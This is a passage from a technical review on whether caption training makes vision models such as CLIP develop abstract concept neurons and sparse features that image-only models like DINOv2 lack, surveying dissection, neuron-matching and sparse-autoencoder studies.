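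Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on CLIP itself in *Sparse CLIP*. They added ReLU to the end of the model and widened its output from 768 to 55,296 neurons. In smaller test runs without ReLU, every output neuron stayed active however wide the output was. In the large models with ReLU, fewer than 1% were active for a typical input. Most of these neurons responded both to images and to related text given to the text encoder. The images that most activated the "dog" neuron included photographs, abstract logos and writing. The less sparse of the two large models classified 77.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model.

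ReLU would do this because it makes the vectors non-negative. The similarity of two non-negative vectors can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if they have no active neuron in common. To push unrelated images and captions as far apart as possible, the model has to activate different neurons for them. It also can't rotate its vectors freely. For example, rotating (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), which contains a negative number. However, all of these models learned from captions, so the experiment shows how a shared direction can become a neuron but not whether captions are necessary for the direction.

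The theory doesn't require captions either. An image-only network with non-negative activations should also tend to give the concepts it learns their own neurons. Zhou and Klindt found some support for this in real networks. In every pairing of four vision models, including the image-only DINOv2, more interpretable neurons were more likely to have a close match in the other model. Captions are therefore more likely to affect which concepts a network learns than whether those concepts line up with neurons.

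### What else could teach the same concepts

An image-only model can learn which things belong together from objects that appear in the same picture. If one of DINO's crops shows a spider and another shows its web, training pushes the model toward similar outputs for the two crops. A masked autoencoder can use the visible part of a web to predict a hidden spider. Some cultural associations could also arise this way, such as the one between piggy banks and coins, which often appear together in pictures.

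Writing inside images could also link names to things, much as captions do. A zoo sign may show a panda above the word "panda", and a DINO model may get the animal in one crop and the word in another. The sign then works like a caption, even though the model receives no separate text. If image-only models learn written names this way, captions are not necessary for such neurons, though written language in the images might be.

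Augmentation, the random changes that DINO makes to its crops, teaches a network to ignore differences in colour and blur, which might help it connect photographs with drawings. Augmentation is a less likely explanation for CLIP's neurons, because Radford and colleagues used only random square crops as augmentation.

How people chose the pictures matters too. CLIP's pictures were gathered using search terms, with a limit of 20,000 pairs per term, so they cover things that have names fairly evenly. A random sample of the internet would contain far more of some subjects than of others. Lastly, the scale of the data could be responsible. Hundreds of millions of varied pictures will include spiders as toys, tattoos, cartoons and costumes, and it may be efficient for a network to represent them all together.

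The following predictions are inferences from how these training methods work.

| Possible source | Prediction for an image-only model trained on CLIP's pictures | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Few or no neurons connect things to names or associations that the pictures do not show | Such neurons are as common as in CLIP |
| Objects that share a picture | Neurons connect spiders to webs, but not things that rarely appear together | Connections are just as strong between things that never share a picture |
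| Embedded text | Neurons connect things to words that often appear beside them | The connections remain after retraining without pictures that contain writing |
| Augmentation | Neurons ignore colour and blur, and perhaps drawing style, but do not connect things to words | Neurons are just as tolerant after training without these changes |
| Selection by search terms | More neurons match things with common names than after training on a random sample of pictures | Both selections produce equally many |
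| Scale and diversity | Abstract neurons become more common as the pictures become more numerous and varied | Their number levels off well below CLIP's |

Several of these could be true at once. A larger set of pictures also contains more signs and labels, so if models trained on more pictures respond better to written names, the cause might be the text in the pictures rather than scale itself. The best words to test would be those that are common in captions but rarely written next to the things they name. If an image-only model connected even these words to their meanings, captions would seem much less important.

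### Why released models make a poor comparison

Looking for the same neurons in the original CLIP and DINO models would be a simple test of the predictions, but the models differ in so many ways that a neuron missing from DINO would be hard to interpret.

- CLIP had far more data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, count 32 passes through CLIP's pictures, and 300 passes through the much smaller ImageNet for DINO. CLIP therefore had over 300 times as many different pictures and 33 times as many viewings.
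- CLIP's training took about 73,000 hours on graphics processors of one type, compared with about 1,000 for DINO.
- The pictures came from different places. DINO learned from ImageNet's photographs, whereas CLIP's pictures came from all over the internet and include comics, logos and memes. A DINO model may have no Spider-Man neuron simply because it has hardly ever seen Spider-Man.
- The architectures differ, since Goh and colleagues studied convolutional networks, while researchers mostly study DINO as a transformer. Even within one network, a layer with ReLU is more likely to have interpretable neurons than one without.
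- Resolution affects whether a network can read small writing. Radford and colleagues increased it along with width and depth when they scaled up their convolutional models, so RN50x4 differs from a standard ResNet-50 in all three.
- DINO's augmentation randomly changes colours, which gives it less reason than CLIP to form a neuron for yellow.

Chance also affects which neurons form, so a fair test would compare how common each type of neuron is across several training runs, using the same stimuli and criteria for every model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed many of the other differences between CLIP and DINO by training both with the same architecture on the same 10 million pictures, but they compared whole representations rather than single neurons.

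## Do image classifiers and self-supervised models have concept neurons of their own?

For years before CLIP, researchers examined single neurons in networks trained without captions and found many that respond to recognizable things. Nearly all of these neurons reach only the lowest grade of abstraction, responding to one category across poses, but the tests had little chance of revealing higher grades.

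### Object detectors in a scene classifier

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels didn't name the objects in a scene. For each unit, the team showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated it most. The workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the regions that didn't fit, and classified the theme by type, from simple colours to whole scenes. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the regions fitted the theme.

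In the scene network's last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Many were quite specific. Each lamp unit preferred a particular type of lamp, and the units for people differed in the size of the figures or the activity they responded to. A network of the same design trained to classify ImageNet objects had 15 units for dogs but fewer object detectors overall.

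Zhou and colleagues also asked why some objects had more units than others. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which it was the most useful clue (0.84) than with how often it appeared in photographs of scenes (0.54). So the units reflected what the training task rewarded more closely than what the pictures contained. This matters for the comparison with caption training, because recognizing the word "spider" on a T-shirt does little to help a network tell a bedroom from an art gallery.

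### How Network Dissection counts detectors

Asking workers about every unit is slow, and their descriptions are hard to compare across networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with an automatic test of each unit in a convolutional layer. They collected images in which people had labelled scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and added colour labels automatically.

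1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and highlight the regions above the threshold.
4. Compare the highlighted regions with the labelled regions for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that is both highlighted and labelled divided by the area that is either. Both areas are totals over all images with labels of the same kind, such as objects.
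5. Count the unit as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

The result for the layer is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

Suppose 1,000 photographs have object labels and 100 positions each, and the threshold highlights 500 of the 100,000 positions. If lamps cover 2,000 positions and 300 of the highlighted ones fall on lamps, the unit's score for lamps is 300 / (500 + 2,000 − 300) = 0.14, so it counts as a lamp detector. If windows cover 6,000 positions and 120 of the highlighted ones fall on windows, its score for windows is 120 / (500 + 6,000 − 120) = 0.02, which is too low for it to count as a window detector.

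The cutoff also works against rare concepts. The threshold highlights 500 positions whatever the unit responds to, so if Spider-Man covered only 15 positions, a unit could score at most 15 / 500 = 0.03, even if it highlighted all 15.

Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the automatic labels for units in a scene-trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They considered only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

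The team then used the test to find out whether the neuron axes matter. Rotating the last convolutional layer at random cut the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, adds that the network was almost as accurate with the rotated layer once the researchers had retrained the layers above it (51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation). Brown and colleagues found a much larger loss, but they rotated one layer after another. The networks in these tests had learned only from class labels, so concepts can line up with neurons without captions.

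### Labels against self-supervision in 2017

Bau and colleagues also applied the test to ten self-supervised networks, all of them AlexNet or close relatives. These had learned from tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, colouring grey pictures, and predicting the sound that went with a video frame. An AlexNet trained on scene labels had detectors for more concepts than any of them. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Exceptions included object detectors in the sound network and head detectors in the jigsaw and colouring networks. The colouring network, which received only grey pictures as input, had almost no colour detectors.

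The longer version of the study added two more self-supervised networks and one that learned from captions. The team trained this last network, a ResNet-18, from scratch to describe photographs, using five human-written captions for each. Many object detectors formed in its last convolutional layer, which suggests that training on captions, like training on labels, produces more object detectors than these self-supervised tasks did.

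However, the network trained with captions was not an AlexNet, and the number of detectors depends on much besides supervision. Deeper designs generally had more detectors. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, with some changes to the layers above it, also produced many more. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, reduced the number significantly. Changing the random starting weights made little difference to the total, so chance probably does not explain the gap between label-trained and self-supervised networks. But these self-supervised methods are several years older than DINO and masked autoencoders, which produce much better representations, so the gap may not apply to newer models.

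Image generators provide some causal evidence that neurons for objects can form without labels or captions. Feucht and Bau describe a generator that learned to produce pictures of churches. When researchers switched off twenty of its tree units, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared from its pictures. They could also add doors by activating door units, but only in sensible places, not in the sky.

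### Neurons that recur across models

Network Dissection can find only concepts on its list. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) avoided the list by looking for neurons that behave alike in different networks. It compared a ResNet-50 classifier, two DINO models, a masked autoencoder and a convolutional CLIP. It linked these networks through image generators, whose neurons can be recorded while they produce a picture.

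The researchers ran 1,600 generated pictures through each of the other networks. They resized the activation maps to match and calculated the correlation between every neuron in the generator and every neuron in each other network, across all pictures and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. If a generator neuron had a match in all five networks, they grouped it with its matches as one set of shared neurons. They then merged sets whose generator neurons behaved alike.

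About 50 shared concepts typically emerged for each dataset. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, they included the fish, the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, and contours, shading and skin tone. Pictures generated to activate one neuron showed that it responded to the colour red, although it could have been mistaken for a hat detector. These concepts are mostly parts, colours and outlines, so they rank at or below the lowest grade of abstraction.

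There is some evidence for the next grade, in which neurons respond to both photographs and drawings. The researchers recorded how the shared neurons responded to sketches and cartoons, then searched for generated photographs in which the matching neurons had similar activation maps. These photographs kept the pose and layout of the drawings, so at least some of the neurons probably respond to drawn noses, ears or outlines. But the search used many neurons at once, so it doesn't show that any one of them responds to a whole category in both photographs and drawings.

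Agreement between networks can also be misleading. In one picture of a dog, neurons in both DINO and the generator responded where the tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible. These neurons may have learned to respond to a tongue's surroundings rather than the tongue itself.

For the question about captions, though, the main limitation is that a neuron needed a match in all five networks and the generator. The procedure would discard a Spider-Man neuron that only CLIP had, or a neuron for a written name that both CLIP and DINO had but a generator of cat pictures lacked. The 50 concepts are therefore a rough minimum for what the networks share, and they don't show what captions add.

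### Larger CLIP and DINOv2 models

The 2023 method failed on diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in repeated steps. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) used newer diffusion models that need only one step. It matched their MLP neurons with those of three families of vision transformer: OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and DINOv2 and Pixio, which learned from images alone. The largest models had about five billion parameters. This time, two neurons were paired only if each was the other's closest match across 50,000 generated pictures of ImageNet classes.

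In all three families, larger models had more shared neurons, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. Their number was proportional to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones. When the team scrambled the order of the inputs to one network, so that the activations being compared came from different places, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

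To check whether generated pictures give the same result as real ones, the team also matched neurons directly between a base-sized OpenCLIP and a DINOv2 model of similar size. Generated pictures yielded about 93% as many matches as real ones, and the two sets of matches had an IoU of roughly 0.8. A transformer trained on captions and one trained on images alone therefore share some neurons, whether the test pictures are real or generated.

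To test whether these neurons were interpretable, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models grew, the share of matched neurons that passed rose, while the share of unmatched neurons that passed fell. Training without captions therefore doesn't prevent interpretable neurons. But a neuron for stripes could pass as easily as one for zebras, so this result does not overturn the 2017 finding that self-supervised networks had mostly texture detectors. DINOv3 did not follow the trend, and its number of shared neurons did not rise steadily with size. The team suspected that the cause was a change in its training that constrains its intermediate representations.

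Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition for neurons. They rank concepts by how much each one helps reduce the training loss, and assume that a concept's importance is proportional to r^(−β), where r is its rank and β is greater than 1. A network with N neurons has a limited budget, proportional to N, for giving concepts clean neurons of their own. In the best allocation, the concept at rank r gets the isolation

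s(r) = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

if r is below a cutoff r₀, and zero otherwise. Isolation compares how much of a neuron's variation comes from the concept with how much comes from everything else. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β), which is why shared neurons become more numerous but make up a smaller proportion of the network.

For example, suppose β is 2 and r₀ is 100. A concept at rank 50 has an isolation of 3, so it accounts for three times as much of its neuron's variation as everything else combined. A concept at rank 150 has an isolation of zero and remains mixed with others. If captions moved the link between spiders and their name from rank 150 to rank 50, that link could gain a neuron it would otherwise lack. The researchers did not apply their model to captions, and the model assumes that the networks it compares rank concepts in the same way. But it is consistent with Zhou and colleagues'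 finding that units represent what is useful for the task.

### Person neurons in face-recognition networks

Bau and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to people in general. Goh and colleagues presumed that face-recognition networks have neurons for specific people, because these networks have to tell individuals apart. Many are trained as classifiers with one class per person, so during training their output layer has a neuron for each person. The hidden layers, however, could represent each person as a direction across several neurons, with no single neuron for that person.

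Even a hidden person neuron would probably reach only the first grade of abstraction. Training rewards the network for giving the same answer to photographs of Halle Berry from different angles and in different lighting, but not for responding to drawings of her unless the training set includes them. Her class label doesn't connect her face to her written name either. Such a neuron would show that captions aren't necessary for recognizing individuals, but it would not be an image-only counterpart of CLIP's person neurons.

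### What these tests could not have found

| Study | Main test images | Highest grade shown | What would hide a Spider-Man neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Photographs of scenes and objects | One category across poses | Workers can describe only what the photographs show |
| Bau and colleagues | Labelled photographs and textures | One category across poses | Spider-Man is not on the list of concepts |
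| *Rosetta Neurons* | Pictures from generators | Perhaps parts across photographs and drawings | The generator and all the other networks must have it too |
| Dravid and colleagues | Generated pictures of ImageNet classes | One category across poses, at most | The pictures are not chosen to show characters or written names |

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from their list, and they planned to extend the list. A missing concept can also lead to a wrong label. For example, a Christmas neuron might count as a tree detector, which would make it look less abstract than it is.

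A longer list of concepts would help with Spider-Man but not much with Christmas, because the method treats every concept as a region of an image and many cultural associations don't correspond to one. Someone can outline Spider-Man in a picture, but it isn't clear which pixels of a living room are Christmas. Written names do have a region, but a label such as "sign" doesn't record which word is written there.

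These tests would probably miss CLIP's Spider-Man neuron too, so finding no such neuron in an image-only model is very weak evidence that the model lacks one. The comparison of InceptionV1's unit 483 with the Spider-Man neuron is more informative because it included drawings and text, but it covered only one unit in the classifier.

### Using CLIP to name neurons

Some newer tools replace the fixed list with a model that can score almost any word or phrase. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to choose a neuron's name. It computes the dot product of CLIP's vector for each test image with its vector for each candidate word, which gives every word a list of scores across the images. It then records the neuron's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores follow those activations most closely.

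This lets researchers include "Christmas" without outlining it in any picture. But the labels for neurons in other models then depend on CLIP, which was trained on captions. Suppose a DINO neuron responds to shiny pink curves and the test images include many piggy banks. CLIP associates piggy banks with money, so the method might name the neuron "finance" even if it doesn't respond to coins or banknotes. The method could also miss a consistent visual pattern that a neuron responds to, either because CLIP represents the pattern poorly or because no candidate word describes it. The first error would make image-only models look more like CLIP, and the second would make them look less interpretable than they are.

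Language models, like CLIP, can introduce errors when they name features. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied names that language models give to sparse features based on the images that activate each feature most. One feature for thin, tangled branches was named after a bird perched on a branch. The team examined 300 features for which the usual method did especially badly compared with their own. When they gave the explaining model heatmaps of where a feature was active, it described a background as an animal in 125 of the 300 cases. When they hid the inactive parts of the images, this happened in about 20.

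The researchers' alternative is to add the feature to the network's activations while it processes a blank white image, and then ask the attached language model to describe the image. None of the resulting descriptions contained this error, but they were less accurate in other ways. In tests on Gemma 3's image encoder, pictures generated from the descriptions activated the feature more strongly than random images did 67.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the usual method with heatmaps and 83.8% for a combination of the two. The alternative method also needs a language model that can interpret the image encoder's output. A plain DINO model doesn't have one, and attaching one would again leave naming the features to a model trained on language.

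A more general safeguard is to test each name on new images. Dravid and colleagues checked GPT-5.4 this way on neurons from OpenCLIP. GPT-5.4 saw a neuron's top 20 images, then predicted which of ten others would activate the neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the new images came from the same collection, so the test might not distinguish a neuron that responds only to spiders from one that also responds to the word "spider".

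Researchers can avoid naming neurons by checking whether any single neuron in an image-only model responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of spiders and images of the word "spider", but not to other animals or words. People still have to choose the images, but they don't need a model trained on captions to interpret the result.

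## Do the sparse features of CLIP differ from those of image-only models?

A search for single neurons that respond to spiders, drawings of spiders and the word "spider" would miss any concept that a model spreads over several neurons. It could also make two models look different when they encode the same information along different axes. Suppose models A and B each have three neurons with the following activations.

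| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| Scooter | (0, 1, 0) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |
| Teapot | (0, 0, 1) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |

Model B's vectors are model A's vectors, rotated. Model A has one neuron for each thing, but every neuron in model B responds equally to two of them, so someone counting spider neurons in model B would find none. But the sum 2/3 × neuron 1 + 2/3 × neuron 2 − 1/3 × neuron 3 is 1 for the spider and 0 for the other two. Bau and colleagues' random rotation had a similar effect in a real network. Sparse features offer a fairer comparison because a sparse autoencoder learns its own axes from each model's activations.

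### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

As before, h is the vector of a layer's activations, D is the dictionary of directions and z holds one coefficient for each direction. The basic sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the coefficients, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from them:

z = ReLU((h − b)W + a)

ĥ = zD + b

The weights W, the dictionary D and the offsets a and b all come from training, which minimizes

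L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients, which ReLU keeps from being negative, multiplied by λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Model B shows why the second term favours meaningful directions. Suppose that a picture of a very prominent spider gives the activations (2, 2, −1). A dictionary made of the neuron axes, with the third one reversed, can rebuild them with the coefficients 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5. A dictionary that contains the spider direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) can rebuild them with that direction alone and a coefficient of 3. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the lower loss. Every direction must have length 1, since the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the coefficients by lengthening the directions.

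A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest coefficients for each input.

Researchers usually work out what a feature responds to by looking at the images that give it the highest coefficients, often with the most active patches highlighted. Ferrando and colleagues found that this can mislead researchers into naming a branch feature after the bird on the branch. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) added a causal test in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They change one coefficient, rebuild the activations, add back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the network.

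In one example, they suppressed a feature for blue feathers in CLIP while it processed a photograph of a blue jay. A classifier that used CLIP's output then changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. The test also worked on DINOv2, an image-only model. When they suppressed a feature for sand, a classifier that labels each patch relabeled a beach as "earth" and "water" and hardly changed its other labels. They also found DINOv2 features for paintings, toilets, beds and cars. An image-only model can therefore have sparse features for everyday things, and these features affect the classifiers that use the model's output.

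### Brazil and car crashes

Stevens and colleagues used the same method to compare CLIP with DINOv2. They recorded activations near the end of base-sized transformers of both kinds as the models processed ImageNet photographs, then trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on those activations. They then looked for features that respond to different depictions of the same idea.

One CLIP feature responded to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate, the German football team's kit and Oktoberfest, but not to the Belgian flag. A third responded to symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV.

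They searched DINOv2's dictionary for a counterpart to the Brazil feature. The closest one responded to the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. They found no DINOv2 feature that reliably picked out a country.

The results for accidents were similar. One CLIP feature responded to photographs of crashed cars and planes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal in general. The closest DINOv2 feature responded to only some of these images, and its top ImageNet photographs were unrelated to crashes. Stevens and colleagues concluded that captions give CLIP a signal to group images that look different, which purely visual training lacks.

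The country features are sparse counterparts of the region neurons in the 2021 CLIP. They reach the highest grade of abstraction because a flag's shape is nothing like a pavement's. The accident feature responds to both photographs and drawings. None of these examples tests whether a feature responds to a written name.

The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence about captions. Stevens and colleagues found the examples by hand and did not report how many abstract features each model has. They also chose the autoencoders' sparsity and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features. They started with CLIP's features and then looked for them in DINOv2, so they could find concepts that DINOv2 lacks but not concepts that CLIP lacks. The two models were also trained on different images, and DINOv2's training data may simply have included fewer images of Brazil.

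A model can also represent a concept that its autoencoder's dictionary lacks. The autoencoders learned from ImageNet photographs, which have no classes for countries, so a Brazil direction would do little to reduce the reconstruction error. However, CLIP's autoencoder learned from the same photographs and still found a Brazil direction, which suggests that the direction is at least more prominent in CLIP than in DINOv2. Researchers could test whether DINOv2 has the direction at all by training a linear classifier on its activations to tell Brazilian scenes from Argentine ones.

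### One dictionary for three models

When two models have separate dictionaries, a feature without a match could reflect a difference between the models or between the dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training one autoencoder on three transformers: a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, DINOv2, and SigLIP, which learns from captioned images much as CLIP does. *Rosetta Neurons* matched neurons after training, whereas this method matches features while training the autoencoder.

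Each model has its own encoder and dictionary, but all three share one list of 6,144 coefficients. At each training step, the procedure picks a model at random, encodes its activations for a batch of images, and uses the resulting coefficients to rebuild the activations of all three models. The loss is the total error across the three. Each coefficient therefore has to represent roughly the same thing in every model.

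To find out which features the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each feature was active for each model. If pᵢ is the fraction of a feature's activity that comes from model i, its firing entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3.

A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often for all three models, 0.63 if it is active equally often for two and never for the third, and 0 if it is active for only one. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, another large group scored about 0.6, and few scored below 0.2.

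A feature could be active equally often in all three models but on different images, so the researchers also measured how often it was active in all three on the same patch of the same image. This shared activity made up 34% of feature activity in SigLIP and 33% in the label-trained classifier, but only 27% in DINOv2. The features most often active in all three models at once also tended to contribute most to the reconstruction. They included those for yellow, blue, thin wiry objects, bolts, dogs' faces and animals' open jaws.

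The caption-trained and label-trained models thus have more in common with each other than either has with DINOv2. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's architecture and self-distillation may be responsible. Another possibility is that training on either captions or labels rewards a network for sorting images into categories that people have names for.

The features that were active only for DINOv2 responded to lines that converge on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, ground that slopes uphill, and the corners of boxes. This makes sense because DINOv2 learns by matching different crops of the same image, which rewards it for keeping track of geometry. Some features that were active only for SigLIP responded to both the visual and the written form of a concept.

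This last finding comes closest to answering the original question, because it suggests that features of this kind occur in a caption-trained model but not in the other two. But low entropy only means that a feature was rarely active for the other models on ImageNet photographs, few of which were chosen for their writing. DINOv2 might still link words to things in images with more text. SigLIP was also trained on different images, which probably contained far more writing than ImageNet does.

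The method favours shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct the activations of three models lowers the loss more than one that helps with a single model. This partly explains why so few features were model-specific. Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder on each model and looked for the shared features in its dictionary, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Only 23% of the shared features had a match in SigLIP's dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the label-trained classifier's. The features an autoencoder finds therefore depend heavily on how it is trained.

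### Scores depend on the model that measures similarity

Counting abstract features by hand is slow, so several teams have tried to score features automatically. For example, the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses DINOv2 to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other.

The team checked the score against human judgement by asking 71 people which of two image sets was more focused on one thing. They agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two sets' scores were nearly equal and 94% when they were far apart.

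The team also varied the number of features. When the dictionary had only as many features as the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, far above the best neuron. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better axes, not a larger dictionary. With 64 times as many features, the best one scored 1.00 at every layer. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a very high-scoring feature, so comparing the best features of two models is fair only if their dictionaries are the same size.

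The choice of DINOv2 matters more for the question about captions. Suppose one feature responds equally to four photographs of spiders, and DINOv2 gives every pair a similarity of 0.8. The feature scores 0.8. A second feature responds equally to two photographs of spiders and two images of the word "spider". If DINOv2 gives the two matching pairs a similarity of 0.8 and the four mixed pairs 0.1, the weighted average is (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.33, so the second feature scores much lower even though it is more abstract. If CLIP measured the similarity instead and gave the mixed pairs 0.6, the same feature would score 0.67.

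Qin and colleagues used CLIP to score their sparse version of CLIP. Their measure, clarity, is the average similarity of the images that activate a feature. On ImageNet photographs, it was 0.56 for their sparser model and 0.52 for an autoencoder trained on an ordinary CLIP, compared with 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. Features that group images the way CLIP does would tend to score higher, so clarity would not be a fair way to compare CLIP with DINOv2.

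In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tried to score features without using image similarity. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model describe each square in words. A language model read the descriptions for five of the images that most activated a feature, along with the feature's activation in each square, and guessed what the feature responds to. It then used its guess to predict the activations in ten more images, five of which activated the feature strongly. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

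The team applied this to DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on labels, using three types of autoencoder. The average scores for photographs from 100 ImageNet classes were as follows.

| Type of autoencoder | Active features | DINOv2 | SigLIP | Label-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | about 50% | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Matching pursuit | about 0.8% | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

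Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones left over. SigLIP's features look more interpretable than DINOv2's with the first type of autoencoder and less interpretable with the other two. The three types also differ greatly in sparsity, and the first is hardly sparse, so we can't tell from these figures which difference caused the reversal. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tried only the first type could reach the opposite conclusion from one who tried only one of the others.

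Chiaburu and colleagues also found that their score did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or any of the other common measures. Its correlation with scores based on human guesses was 0.62, but this came from only 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

Their method is also poorly suited to cultural features. The instructions called for descriptions of only textures, shapes and colours, so the Brazilian flag might be described as a yellow diamond on a green background. A language model given that description and one of a patterned pavement would have little reason to guess "Brazil".

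### What the sparse version of CLIP adds

Qin and colleagues' model doesn't need a separate autoencoder, because its output neurons are already sparse. Some of them resemble the features that Stevens and colleagues found. Besides the "dog" neuron, there is a "British" neuron that responds to pictures of banknotes, buildings and food. Of the words given to the text encoder, it responds mostly to city names. Another neuron responds only to David Beckham.

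The researchers saved copies of the model during training to follow how such neurons form. After 1% of training, most neurons already responded to both images and text, although their subjects often changed later. The Beckham neuron first responded to goatees and then to the actor Ryan Gosling. Another began with red fruits and assorted animals, narrowed to rose hips, and ended up responding to dog roses as well. In this model, the visual and verbal sides of a concept were linked early and became more specific together, rather than forming separately and being joined once complete.

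By contrast, most of the sparse features found in ordinary CLIP responded only to images or only to text. Papadimitriou and colleagues, whom Qin and colleagues cite, found these features by training sparse autoencoders on the space that CLIP's image and text encoders share. Yet CLIP can match a picture of a dog to the word "dog", so the two encoders must represent dogs in related ways that most of these features do not capture. If sparse autoencoders can miss this link, failing to find a Brazil feature in DINOv2 is weaker evidence than it seems.

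The comparison with image-only models remains incomplete. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so researchers can test its response to words only by showing them as images. Qin and colleagues did not train an image-only model with the same ReLU and number of outputs. Such a model would show whether a single neuron can respond to photographs, logos and written words without training on captions.

### Shared dimensions in 162 models

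Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared far more models without using neurons or sparse autoencoders. They showed 162 vision models the same 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs from the distance between their activation vectors. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change these distances, so the choice of axes has no effect.

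They then approximated each table of similarities S as

S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has one row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. (This W is unrelated to the encoder weights above.) Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the strength with which each photograph belongs to it. Two photographs count as similar if they belong strongly to the same dimensions. For every pair of models, the team matched the dimensions one to one. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for chance.

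Online raters looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had a theme at least partly about what the objects were, rather than only how they looked. Models trained in different ways therefore share dimensions for kinds of object. The less universal dimensions still mattered, since removing one changed a model's similarities between images about as much as removing a universal one.

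In one test of networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognize objects or scenes had clearly more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise.

Mahner and colleagues also tested the effect of captions while keeping the training pictures the same, which the comparisons of CLIP or SigLIP with DINOv2 did not do. They compared nine transformers trained on the same set of about 15 million captioned pictures. Some were trained with CLIP's objective, some with SimCLR, an image-only method that matches two altered versions of each picture, and some with SLIP, which combines the two. The CLIP models had the lowest universality, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43 after correction for multiple tests). However, the estimated effect was large, and a test with only nine models could easily have missed a real effect.

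A difference would also have been hard to interpret. A dimension found only in caption-trained models would lower those models' universality, even if it were highly abstract. Because all the test images were photographs of objects, the analysis could not have found a dimension that responds to both spiders and the written word "spider".

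## What changes when the training images are held fixed?

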